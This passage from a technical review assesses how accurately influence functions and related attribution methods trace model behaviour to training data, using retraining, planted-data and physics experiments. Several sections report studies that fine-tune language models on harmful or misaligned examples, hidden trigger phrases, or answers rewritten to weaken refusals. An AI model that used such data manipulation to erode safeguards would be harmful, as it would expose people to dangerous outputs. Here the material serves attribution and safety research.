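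But they doubted that retraining was reliable at this scale. When they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one query fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Deleting one photograph in 1.2 million would probably change the loss much less. A shift shared by all 50 retrained models would not affect a correlation, but the results also varied a lot from one retrained model to another. The ImageNet figures may therefore reflect the noise in retraining as much as the accuracy of influence functions.

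### The same estimates against three targets

In 2022, Bae and colleagues compared the same influence estimates with three different reference values. They trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and deleted 20 random training images, one at a time. For each deletion, they retrained from the original starting parameters, retrained from the trained parameters, and computed the proximal Bregman response. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the estimated and actual changes in test loss.

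| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated quantities falls between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. Seven of the ten retraining correlations are within that range, and one of the three outside it is strongly negative. The correlations in the last column are far outside the range, but they overstate the agreement a little, because LeNet's rank correlation with the proximal Bregman response was only 0.52.

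The retraining figures look worse than those from 2020 partly because the researchers chose the deleted images at random. Most training examples have small effects on any one query, so a random sample will consist mainly of those. Basu and colleagues instead deleted the most influential images for a high-loss query. For LeNet retrained from its trained parameters, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 here. The two groups also used different amounts of data and weight decay, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference.

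Bae and colleagues also criticized earlier tests for using strong weight decay and training to full convergence. Both bring the result of retraining closer to the influence estimate, but few people train networks that way. If they are right, the 0.97 on Iris is weak evidence about how well influence estimates work for networks trained in the usual way.

### A disagreement about width and depth

Basu and colleagues (2020) and Bae and colleagues (2022) reached different conclusions about network size. When Basu and colleagues widened a network trained on Iris from 8 to 50 units, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably when they deepened the network to eight layers. They attributed this partly to higher curvature in deeper networks, which would make straight-line extrapolation less accurate. Bae and colleagues found that extrapolation became more accurate as they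 widened a network, and saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts of the discrepancy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measured different things. In 2020 the researchers compared the estimated change in the parameters with the change after retraining and treated the difference as extrapolation error. But that difference also includes the effect of damping and any effect of the extra training. The estimate for a wider network could therefore match retraining less well even if the extrapolation had improved.

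A third group, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), doubted in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the effect existed. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times at each network size and found that neither width nor depth significantly affected the rank correlation. The largest curvature rose with size, as in the 2020 experiment, but the correlation did not fall. They attributed the difference to the lack of repeated runs and statistical tests in the earlier work.

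Their repeats are an improvement, but they also changed the experiment by retraining only the last layer and computing influence only for that layer. As in the dog and fish experiment, freezing the other layers makes the training loss convex, however deep the network is. So finding no effect of depth here doesn't show that influence estimates for the whole network stay accurate as depth increases. Their results on larger datasets agreed with the 2020 results. The correlation was significant for a small fully connected network on MNIST and dropped sharply for larger networks.

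Epifano and colleagues argue that the validation procedure itself may cause the apparent fragility. Among other things, they criticize the use of rank correlation, showing two networks that both score 0.85 although the estimated losses follow the actual ones closely in only one. This matters to someone who needs the size of an effect, but less to someone looking for the most influential examples, since a rank correlation of 0.85 means the order is mostly right.

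Their objection to retraining from the trained parameters is stronger. The query's loss changed smoothly during retraining on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the influence function was computed. Basu and colleagues had also retrained from scratch as a check, and got similar correlations. But in the 2022 table, retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters often give quite different results.

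The reply goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that no evidence yet supports calling the explanations inaccurate. If the test is flawed, a low score doesn't show that the method is inaccurate, but the method has not yet passed a test in large networks. The researchers also could not identify where the procedure fails.

### Noise in the retrained models

A simple calculation shows how much noise can hide. Suppose the true effects of different deletions vary with standard deviation $s$, and the randomness of retraining adds variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then even a method that knew every true effect exactly would have an expected Pearson correlation of about

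$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

with the measured effects. If $s$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, this is 0.10. A perfect method would then look about as bad as the ImageNet estimates did.

The problem gets worse with more data. Epifano and colleagues point out that each example has a weight of 1/150 in Iris but only about 1/60,000 in MNIST. Deleting one example therefore has a smaller effect in a larger dataset, but the randomness of training does not necessarily shrink.

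Deleting many examples at once makes the effect larger. If 500 deletions had independent effects that added up, their total would vary about 22 times as much as a single effect, and the ceiling in the example above would rise from 0.10 to 0.91. Basu and colleagues recommended testing groups for this reason, but their own preliminary group tests also gave low correlations. For a ResNet-18, the correlations for groups of various sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Noise in single deletions therefore can't be the only reason for the low scores.

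Researchers can also average over many retrained models, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues did, or remove the randomness altogether.

### MAGIC and better Hessians

Ilyas and Engstrom removed the randomness when they tested MAGIC, and compared its predictions with the results of deleting random subsets of the data.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images deleted at a time, MAGIC's predictions for a small ResNet had an average LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. The second large test used Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of instructions and answers by updating only a small set of added weights. MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that the researchers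 had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

These results show that a straight-line extrapolation can predict retraining in a deep network, which the earlier experiments had left open. If it never could, computing the derivative more accurately would not help. The extrapolation works very well when 1% of the training data is deleted, at least when training is smooth, but gets worse as the deleted share grows towards 20%.

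The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC is harder to interpret because this test scores them on how well they predict one model's response. They can score poorly even if they correctly estimate the average response of many models. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is the right measure for explaining that particular model, but it overstates the methods' weakness for choosing data to train a future model.

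Most people who compute influence can't replay the training run and have to choose among approximations to the Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* tested these approximations in a controlled classification setting and found that better ones consistently gave better influence scores. This was uncertain beforehand because the 2022 analysis had found that errors in the computation were small compared with the differences between the possible targets, so a more exact Hessian might only have given a more accurate estimate of the wrong target. The result supports the work on methods such as EK-FAC, although a consistent improvement doesn't mean that the best score was high.

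### The optimizer and the learning rate

Methods that follow the training run can fail if they assume the wrong optimizer. Deng and colleagues measured how much it helps to account for AdamW instead of assuming plain gradient descent. Their ground truth was the effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. This is a smaller change than deleting the example from the dataset, which would usually remove it from several steps.

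At the lowest learning rate tested for each model, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, an older language model, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlation for Llama rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. The corrected method did worst on a small convolutional network with a high learning rate, where the correlation was 0.09. When few training steps remained, however, the corrected scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested on the small networks.

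The researchers also derived a formula that uses the original training run to estimate the error of each score, without retraining. In small MNIST networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the size of the actual error. If this holds for larger models, a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

The same trade-off appeared when they used the scores to choose data during training. A longer horizon includes more of an example's later effects but makes the estimate less accurate. In an MNIST network, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

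### A full pretraining run

Ilyas and Engstrom ran their tests on a small image network that trains in a few minutes and on language model fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* reports on a much longer run, in which a language model with 86 million parameters learned arithmetic from scratch over 30,518 steps.

Almost 45% of the scores came out infinite or undefined because the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as the computation worked backward through training. At that rate it grows by a factor of $10^{38}$ within 22,000 steps, which is close to the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can hold. Capping the size of the derivative at each step made every score finite, but the scores were still inaccurate, with an LDS of 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another.

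Each of these two figures comes from only 12 retrained models, so a correlation would have to be almost 0.6 to be statistically significant. The test therefore rules out near-perfect accuracy like that of the shorter runs, but not a moderate relationship.

Influence functions predicted the results of retraining far better over short stretches of training. The researchers resumed training a larger model, with 152 million parameters, from four checkpoints, trained it for 100 steps on new text, and computed influence over those steps alone. They then retrained 48 times from each checkpoint, deleting a different 1% of the text each time. The median LDS was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the fourth, where the model had just begun to solve the test problems.

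With the smaller model, the scores got worse as the stretch of training got longer. At 256 passages per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also gave poor results, but batch size and the number of steps changed together in those tests. The decline fits Schioppa and colleagues' earlier finding that an influence score predicts the effect of only a limited amount of further training.

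Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint did badly even over short stretches, with an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21. Yet its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful text for the arithmetic problems and web pages among the most harmful. Reading only the top-ranked passages would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Even the accurate scores were accurate for only one training run, so a passage's rank is not a lasting property of the passage. The researchers scored the same passages again after changing the batch size, the optimizer or a small constant inside it, and the rank correlations between the resulting lists were between −0.01 and 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.08, and the top 5% of passages in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

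Broader patterns did carry over between runs. The arithmetic came in four formats, and two of them, worked examples and lists of simple facts, made up a similarly large share of the extreme scores in different runs. When accuracy began to rise, these two formats were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of passages as in the text overall. They were over-represented by about as much among the most harmful 5%, so the pattern shows that the model was sensitive to these formats but doesn't show whether they helped it.

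### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

People who use influence scores often want to change a model's behaviour by changing its data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared three ways of doing this while fine-tuning four language models with one to seven billion parameters. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions, then selected the 2.5% predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most.

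The researchers deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its instructions and rewrote the answers. They did the same to random groups of equal size, and kept the order of the data fixed. Deletion and upweighting had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made them abstain less. Both effects were much larger than when they rewrote random examples.

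Another version of the experiment tested how well the largest model refused dangerous requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behavior. The unmodified model scored 0.841. "Helpful" examples are those that should strengthen refusal.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
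| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Contrary to the prediction, doubling the weight of the helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones made it slightly safer. Deleting the two groups had the same effect. These differences are small enough to be noise, but effects this small are still a poor result for a method meant to find the examples with the largest effects.

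Only rewriting to discourage refusal changed this score substantially, and rewriting the helpful examples this way did the most damage. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful examples to encourage refusal raised the score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random ones barely changed it. The model also became worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Its score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

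Luo and colleagues conclude that the influential examples are useful places to intervene even though reweighting them does little. The rewriting results show that the highly ranked examples are relevant to the behaviour, but they don't test the influence formula, because rewriting an example replaces the gradient that the formula used with a new one. The researchers also compared the influence ranking with a simpler one, based on how strongly each example activated the model's internal signal for unanswerable questions. The simpler ranking worked about as well for weakening abstention but much less well for strengthening it, probably because many of the examples selected with it already contained abstentions.

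Deletion could have failed for several reasons, which this experiment doesn't separate. The remaining 97.5% of the data may contain close substitutes for the deleted examples. Another possible reason is that EK-FAC estimates the proximal Bregman response, which can differ greatly from the result of retraining.

### What deletion tests cannot show

A deletion test is evidence only about the kind of deletion it used. The LDS usually tests random deletions, in which a few hundred unrelated examples each contribute a little. Removing the top-ranked documents for a query is a targeted deletion, often of similar documents, which are the most likely to interact. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting its 500 highest-ranked images would have the predicted effect.

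These retraining experiments are also limited in scale. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it. The longest test on a model trained from scratch used one with 86 million parameters. For the far larger models that Grosse and colleagues studied, repeating pretraining dozens of times to check the scores would take enormous computation.

A small effect also does not prove that the network made no use of an example, since it might have learned the same thing from others. Adding up individual scores can therefore miss how much the network relies on a group of examples. In *MathaMAGICal*, the scores of the worked examples averaged close to zero in the short stretches of training, because the helpful and harmful ones nearly cancelled out. The researchers then resumed training without any worked examples, from the point where the 152-million-parameter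 model was starting to solve the test problems. After eight passes through the remaining data, it solved none of the 200 problems, while models that had lost the same amount of randomly chosen text solved 148 on average.

Even this clear result doesn't establish what the model had learned from the worked examples. They show how to use one result in the next calculation, but they are also the only training text in the same format as the test problems. The model retrained without them may be worse at the arithmetic, the format or both. Deleting the lists of simple facts, which share neither feature, also lowered the score, to 126, so the format can't explain every drop in the score. To separate the two, a researcher would have to change the format of the worked examples but not the arithmetic.

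## Experiments where the responsible data are known in advance

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting or isolating the training data responsible for a particular behaviour, then checking whether the method ranks those data highly. This reduces an uncertainty in deletion tests, where retraining without the data shows how much they mattered, but often not what the model had learned from them. Scoring the ranking needs no retraining, so researchers can test many more queries than they could with deletion. But the score is meaningful only if they are right about which data are responsible.

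### Wrong labels and a skewed sample

Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails, flipped the spam label on a random 10% of them, and trained a logistic regression on the altered data. To find the flipped labels, they ranked the emails by self-influence, which is an example's estimated influence on its own loss. They simulated a person checking emails from the top of the list and correcting any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats, following this ranking repaired the dataset with less checking than picking emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss.

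But finding wrong labels doesn't require exact estimates, as Bae and colleagues argued. A mislabelled example usually has a large gradient, so it ranks near the top even if its estimated effect is far off. In the three-point example from earlier, the self-influences are 0.74 for the outlier $(3,6)$, 0.47 for $(2,2)$ and 0.03 for $(1,1)$. Refitting the line without each point raises the loss on that point by 3.93, 0.79 and 0.03. The order is right, so a person would check the outlier first, even though the formula understates its effect fivefold. Self-influence also can't be negative when the curvature is positive, so this test doesn't show whether a method can tell helpful examples from harmful ones.

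Koh and Liang tested this with their other planted error. They trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. After they removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. As expected, the three who had been readmitted were harmful and the fourth was helpful. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence functions clearly succeeded here, although the model was convex and the planted cause was very simple.

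### A corpus split in two

The November 2026 study *Under the Influence* ran a harder test on language models trained from scratch. For each property of interest, the researchers followed three steps:

1. Split the corpus into the sentences that have the property and the rest.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the rest alone. Keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
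3. Rank training sentences by their influence on each of these queries, and count how many of the top ten come from the isolated part.

The second step is the main advance over earlier work, which mostly assumed that models learn a property from the data that have it. The researchers used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four grammatical properties, using pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for the largest training set.

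| Property | Correct / incorrect sentence | Accuracy, whole corpus | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with the property, best influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | Up to 86% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
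| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | About 30% |

The 86% for existential "there" describes only the small share of queries that depended on such sentences, since the model trained with them filtered out still got 91.3% of the pairs right. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples. For reflexives and negative polarity items, removing the relevant sentences brought accuracy close to guessing, so it is much clearer where the model had learned the rule.

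These rankings scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. This contrast cancels most of what the two sentences share. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar lists for existential "there" and wh-islands, but not for reflexives and negative polarity items, where the contrast was essential. Someone investigating an ordinary output has no such pair, so their results would probably be worse than those in the table.

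K-FAC did best of the influence methods on all four properties, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The researchers also ran BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on wh-islands, and did worse on the other two properties. The perfect score is probably due in part to the experiment's design. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in a word like "himself", so the keyword contrast amounts to a search for that word, and the isolated part consists of sentences containing such words. Even so, BM25 found those sentences better than the influence functions did.

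### Facts in the same study

For each fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers isolated every sentence that named both entities. They also isolated sentences that named only one of them, if that entity was mentioned fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings.

Removing this text had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on the 601 facts with enough support in the general corpus, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts for a model trained on Wikipedia.

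The fall of 3.7 points on the general corpus amounts to a net loss of about 22 facts. The model trained without the text lost 52 facts, so it must have gained about 30 that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute the gains to less interference. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model can correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and the study used only one random seed. If chance produced most of the gains, it probably produced a similar number of losses, so more than half of the 52 lost facts may have had nothing to do with the removed text. The retrieval test has no right answer for those facts. The proportions for Wikipedia are similar.

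At most 35% of the top ten texts named both entities in the general corpus, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two, and 22%, including some of the same texts, had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to unit normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight when the text is very short.

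A sentence naming only one entity counted as a miss. But for less common entities, the researchers had removed such sentences from the second model's training data, so some of the "misses" were part of the text whose removal may have caused the model to lose the fact. BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, but this comparison has a similar problem. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so contrasting them by keyword amounts to searching for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

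### Keyword search against gradients

Earlier tests had also compared influence methods with keyword search. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they state. They kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, then checked how high each method ranked the sentences stating them. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a fact whose first correct sentence is in fourth place scores 0.25.

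BM25 scored 0.78. The best version of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over training, scored 0.62, or 0.68 when combined with the similarity of the model's internal representations. TracIn scored lower even though it only had to rank a shortlist that always included every correct sentence.

Akyürek and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may have partly known a fact before fine-tuning, which leaves little gradient for the method to detect. They call this saturation. Real sentences about a fact also tend to use the same names as the query, which helps keyword search. To remove both problems, they invented 5,000 entities with several names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and made up facts about them. TracIn then scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. A gradient method can evidently find the source of a fact that is new to the model and appears in varied wording. The size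 of TracIn's lead is less certain, because the shortlist makes its score an upper limit, while BM25's is exact.

Park and colleagues got a similar result on the real facts, where TRAK scored 0.42 and BM25 scored 0.77. But they then checked whether the benchmark's answers were right by removing three sets of texts in turn and fine-tuning the model again each time. They measured the drop in accuracy on 50 queries, averaged over eight models. Accuracy fell by 12% when they removed the texts that the benchmark lists as correct, by 10% when they removed BM25's choices, and by 34% when they removed TRAK's.

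The method that did worse on the benchmark was much better at finding the texts the model depended on. Park and colleagues suggest that a model may combine facts from separate texts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern of wording, so a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it answer "Korean" for a person from Korea. They distinguish fact tracing, which looks for a text that supports a statement, from behaviour tracing, which looks for the texts that caused the model to make it. Keyword search may be better for fact tracing.

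Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same split when they searched all 365 million passages of an eight-billion-parameter model's pretraining corpus. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for TrackStar. TrackStar's top ten included a passage stating the fact for about half of the 5,415 facts.

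Retraining such a model wasn't feasible, so they took one more training step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences annotated as stating the fact. These tests are weaker evidence than Park and colleagues' deletion test. An extra step along a passage's gradient is close to what gradient similarity measures, so the tests favour gradient methods. They also don't show what the model would have been like without the passage.

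The results of Chang and colleagues also suggest that tests on shortlists can be misleading. TRAK scored 0.40 when each query had 300 distractors, as in earlier tests, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to TRAK's output function and its lack of unit normalisation. Normalising the gradients raised the score of plain gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.27.

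### Planted instructions in fine-tuning

The strongest case against influence functions in language models comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful requests with harmful answers, mixed with harmless examples. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 230 harmless examples, one of the models, Llama 2, complied with 90% of new harmful requests. It had complied with under 1% before fine-tuning, and did the same after training on harmless examples only, so the planted examples clearly caused the change.

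For each harmful answer the model gave, Li and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the harmful examples. They compared three influence methods with a simple alternative that matches the model's internal representations of the query and each training example.

| Harmful examples in the mixture | Influence methods, Llama 2 | Influence methods, Mistral | Matching representations, both models |
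|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93–95% | 83–93% | 98–100% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 8–35% | 98% |
| 8% | 0–7% | 10–21% | 96–98% |

Picking an example at random would succeed 8% of the time in the last row, so the influence methods did no better than chance for Llama 2. When the model explained how to commit insider trading, two of the methods traced the answer to a training example about linear regression. The influence methods also did badly at matching sentences that express the same emotion, and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase when there were several triggers. But on arithmetic problems, they matched the type of calculation at least 94% of the time.

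These tests favour methods that look for similarity, because the expected answer is always an example of the same kind as the query. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammatical transformations, the examples chosen by matching representations produced more accurate models. This shows that they were better training data, but not what effect deleting them would have.

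Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failures. The first is that when the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, damping makes its inverse nearly proportional to the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has almost no effect. Their results fit this explanation, since LiSSA and plain gradient similarity scored almost the same. The argument is less convincing in general, because with the Gauss–Newton matrix, the training gradients lie in the directions that have curvature. A correction that affects only those directions can still matter a great deal.

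The second reason is that fine-tuning may not have converged, and the influence rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to the next. The third is that a change in parameters may not reflect a change in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model comply. However, an influence function accounts for the direction of the movement as well as its distance, because it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient.

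The choice of methods may explain some of the failures too. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and their formula omits unit normalisation, which made a large difference for Chang and colleagues. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used EK-FAC on models of similar size and got better results. They fine-tuned the models on equal parts harmless data and misaligned data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained, the models scored much lower for "evil" behaviour. Their own variant, which did best, replaces the loss on a particular answer with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait, because using a single answer tends to give high ranks to examples that merely share its wording.

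Kowal and colleagues also found that some misaligned examples did more damage than others. A method that ranks a mildly misaligned example low may be estimating its effect correctly, but will score lower on a test that only checks labels.

### Error or indirect support

When a method retrieves an example without the planted property, it may have made a mistake, or it may have found something that did teach the model. Reading the example seldom settles which. In *Under the Influence*, many of the retrieved sentences that lacked the full grammatical property had part of it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself", because it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Chang and colleagues' top result for the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was a passage about a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the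 city from the name. But their top result for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics, which is hard to see as anything but noise.

Removing the doubtful examples and retraining the model shows whether they affected it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and relative influence. They then used hand-written rules to remove from the ranking every sentence that directly showed the phenomenon, and took the top 60,000 that remained. These sentences would all count as misses in a retrieval test.

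For every phenomenon and every model, removing the influential sentences from the corpus lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12, even though all the direct examples stayed in the training data. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones, as did removing 60,000 direct examples for the five phenomena that had that many. The effect was mostly specific to the phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

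This is good evidence that influence functions find indirect support, and that a retrieval score can understate their accuracy. But it doesn't show that every sentence scored as a miss mattered, because the test removes 60,000 sentences at once, and the models' accuracy would still fall if only a third of them mattered. The largest losses generally came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, where removing the sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences about the artificial wording of the test pairs. *Under the Influence* did not retrain without its partial matches, so it is plausible but untested that they played a role there.

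Which sentences count as indirect also depends on the filter. One of the supporting sentences for the rule behind "this sketch" and "these sketches" contains "those products". This is a direct example of the same rule, and the filter missed it only because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so they don't know how many of the 60,000 sentences were direct examples the filter missed.

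## Case studies in physics: did the network learn the right quantity?

For some materials, physicists already know from theory which quantity separates one phase of matter from another, so they can check the influential training examples against it without planting anything in the data.

### Phases of matter and order parameters

A phase is a form of matter, such as liquid water or ice, and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another. An order parameter is a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. For iron, it is the magnetisation, which is zero above about 770 °C because the magnetic directions of the atoms cancel out. Below that temperature they line up, and the magnetisation grows as the iron cools.

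Physicists usually find the order parameter of a new system through intuition and educated guesses. A network can learn to classify the phases without being given one, but its accuracy doesn't reveal which property of the data it used. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Detection with Neural Networks*, used influence functions to try to identify that property. They chose the one-dimensional extended Fermi-Hubbard model, whose order parameters were already known.

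### Six particles on twelve sites

The system is a ring of 12 sites that holds six fermions, particles that can't share a site. They hop between neighbouring sites with strength $J$, and particles on neighbouring sites repel each other with strength $V_1$. When the repulsion is weak, the system is a Luttinger liquid, in which the particles move freely and each site is occupied half the time. When the repulsion is strong, the system is a charge-density wave, in which the particles occupy every other site (101010101010).

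The order parameter is the average difference in density between neighbouring sites,

$$O=\frac1L\sum_i|n_i-n_{i+1}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of sites and $n_i$ is the average number of particles on site $i$. In the liquid every $n_i$ is 0.5, so $O=0$. In a perfect wave the densities alternate between 1 and 0, so $O=1$.

Six particles can be placed on 12 sites in 924 ways, and a quantum state assigns a number to each arrangement. Dawid and colleagues computed the lowest-energy state, or ground state, for many values of $V_1/J$ between 0 and 40. They labelled each state by its phase, with the transition at $V_1/J=1$, and trained a 720-parameter convolutional network on the lists of 924 numbers. The network never received $V_1/J$ or the order parameter, and the states came in random order. A penalty on large parameters discouraged overconfident predictions. The study's networks were between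 89% and 96% accurate.

### The expected pattern and the observed one

If the network had learned the order parameter, it would not distinguish between the liquid training states, because $O=0$ for all of them. They should therefore form a flat line on a plot of influence against $V_1/J$. In the wave phase, the most helpful training states should be those whose order parameter is closest to the query's. The most harmful ones should lie just across the transition, where the order parameter is nearly the same but the label is different.

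Most of the plots followed a pattern that depended on the query's phase. For queries in the liquid, the liquid training states all had nearly the same influence, and the most harmful states were the wave states nearest the transition. For queries in the wave phase, influence tracked the growth of the order parameter, and the most helpful states lay close to the query, shifted slightly towards the transition. For queries deep in the wave phase, every influence was small because the network was nearly certain of its answer, which makes the query's gradient tiny. The most harmful states for such a query had the same label as the query but lay close to the transition.

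The main deviation was that the line for the liquid states sloped, most visibly for queries on the wave side. Dawid and colleagues give three numerical causes:

1. The particles can form two equivalent waves, 1010… and 0101…. To make the calculation settle on one, the researchers added a weak field that favours it. The field leaves the order parameter slightly above zero in the liquid, and it rises slowly towards the transition.
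2. The data therefore contain no exact transition point. The researchers placed it where the order parameter exceeds ten times the field, which is partly arbitrary.
3. A ring of 12 sites is too small for a sharp transition.

They support this explanation with states from mean-field theory, a simpler approximation. Among these, the most influential liquid states were scattered at random, as expected. But they report that their results stay the same without the field and don't depend on the size of the system. If "results" includes the slope, neither the field nor the size can be the main cause of the slope.

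### Moving the transition

Every state in this experiment came from a single line of increasing $V_1/J$, along which the order parameter also rises. The patterns could therefore mean that the network had learned to estimate $V_1/J$ from the states and was comparing them by that value instead of by the order parameter.

To separate the effect of the order parameter from that of $V_1/J$, Dawid and colleagues added a repulsion between next-nearest neighbours, with strength $V_2=0.25V_1$. This moved the transition from $V_1/J=1$ to 1.85. They took queries from the new line but kept the original network and its training states. A query now had a smaller order parameter than the training state at the same $V_1/J$. The most helpful training states shifted to those with an order parameter similar to the query's. For example, a liquid query just below 1.85 resembled training states just below 1.

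This is the best evidence in the study, because it contradicts a specific alternative. It doesn't rule out that the network learned another quantity that shifts along with the transition.

### A phase with no label

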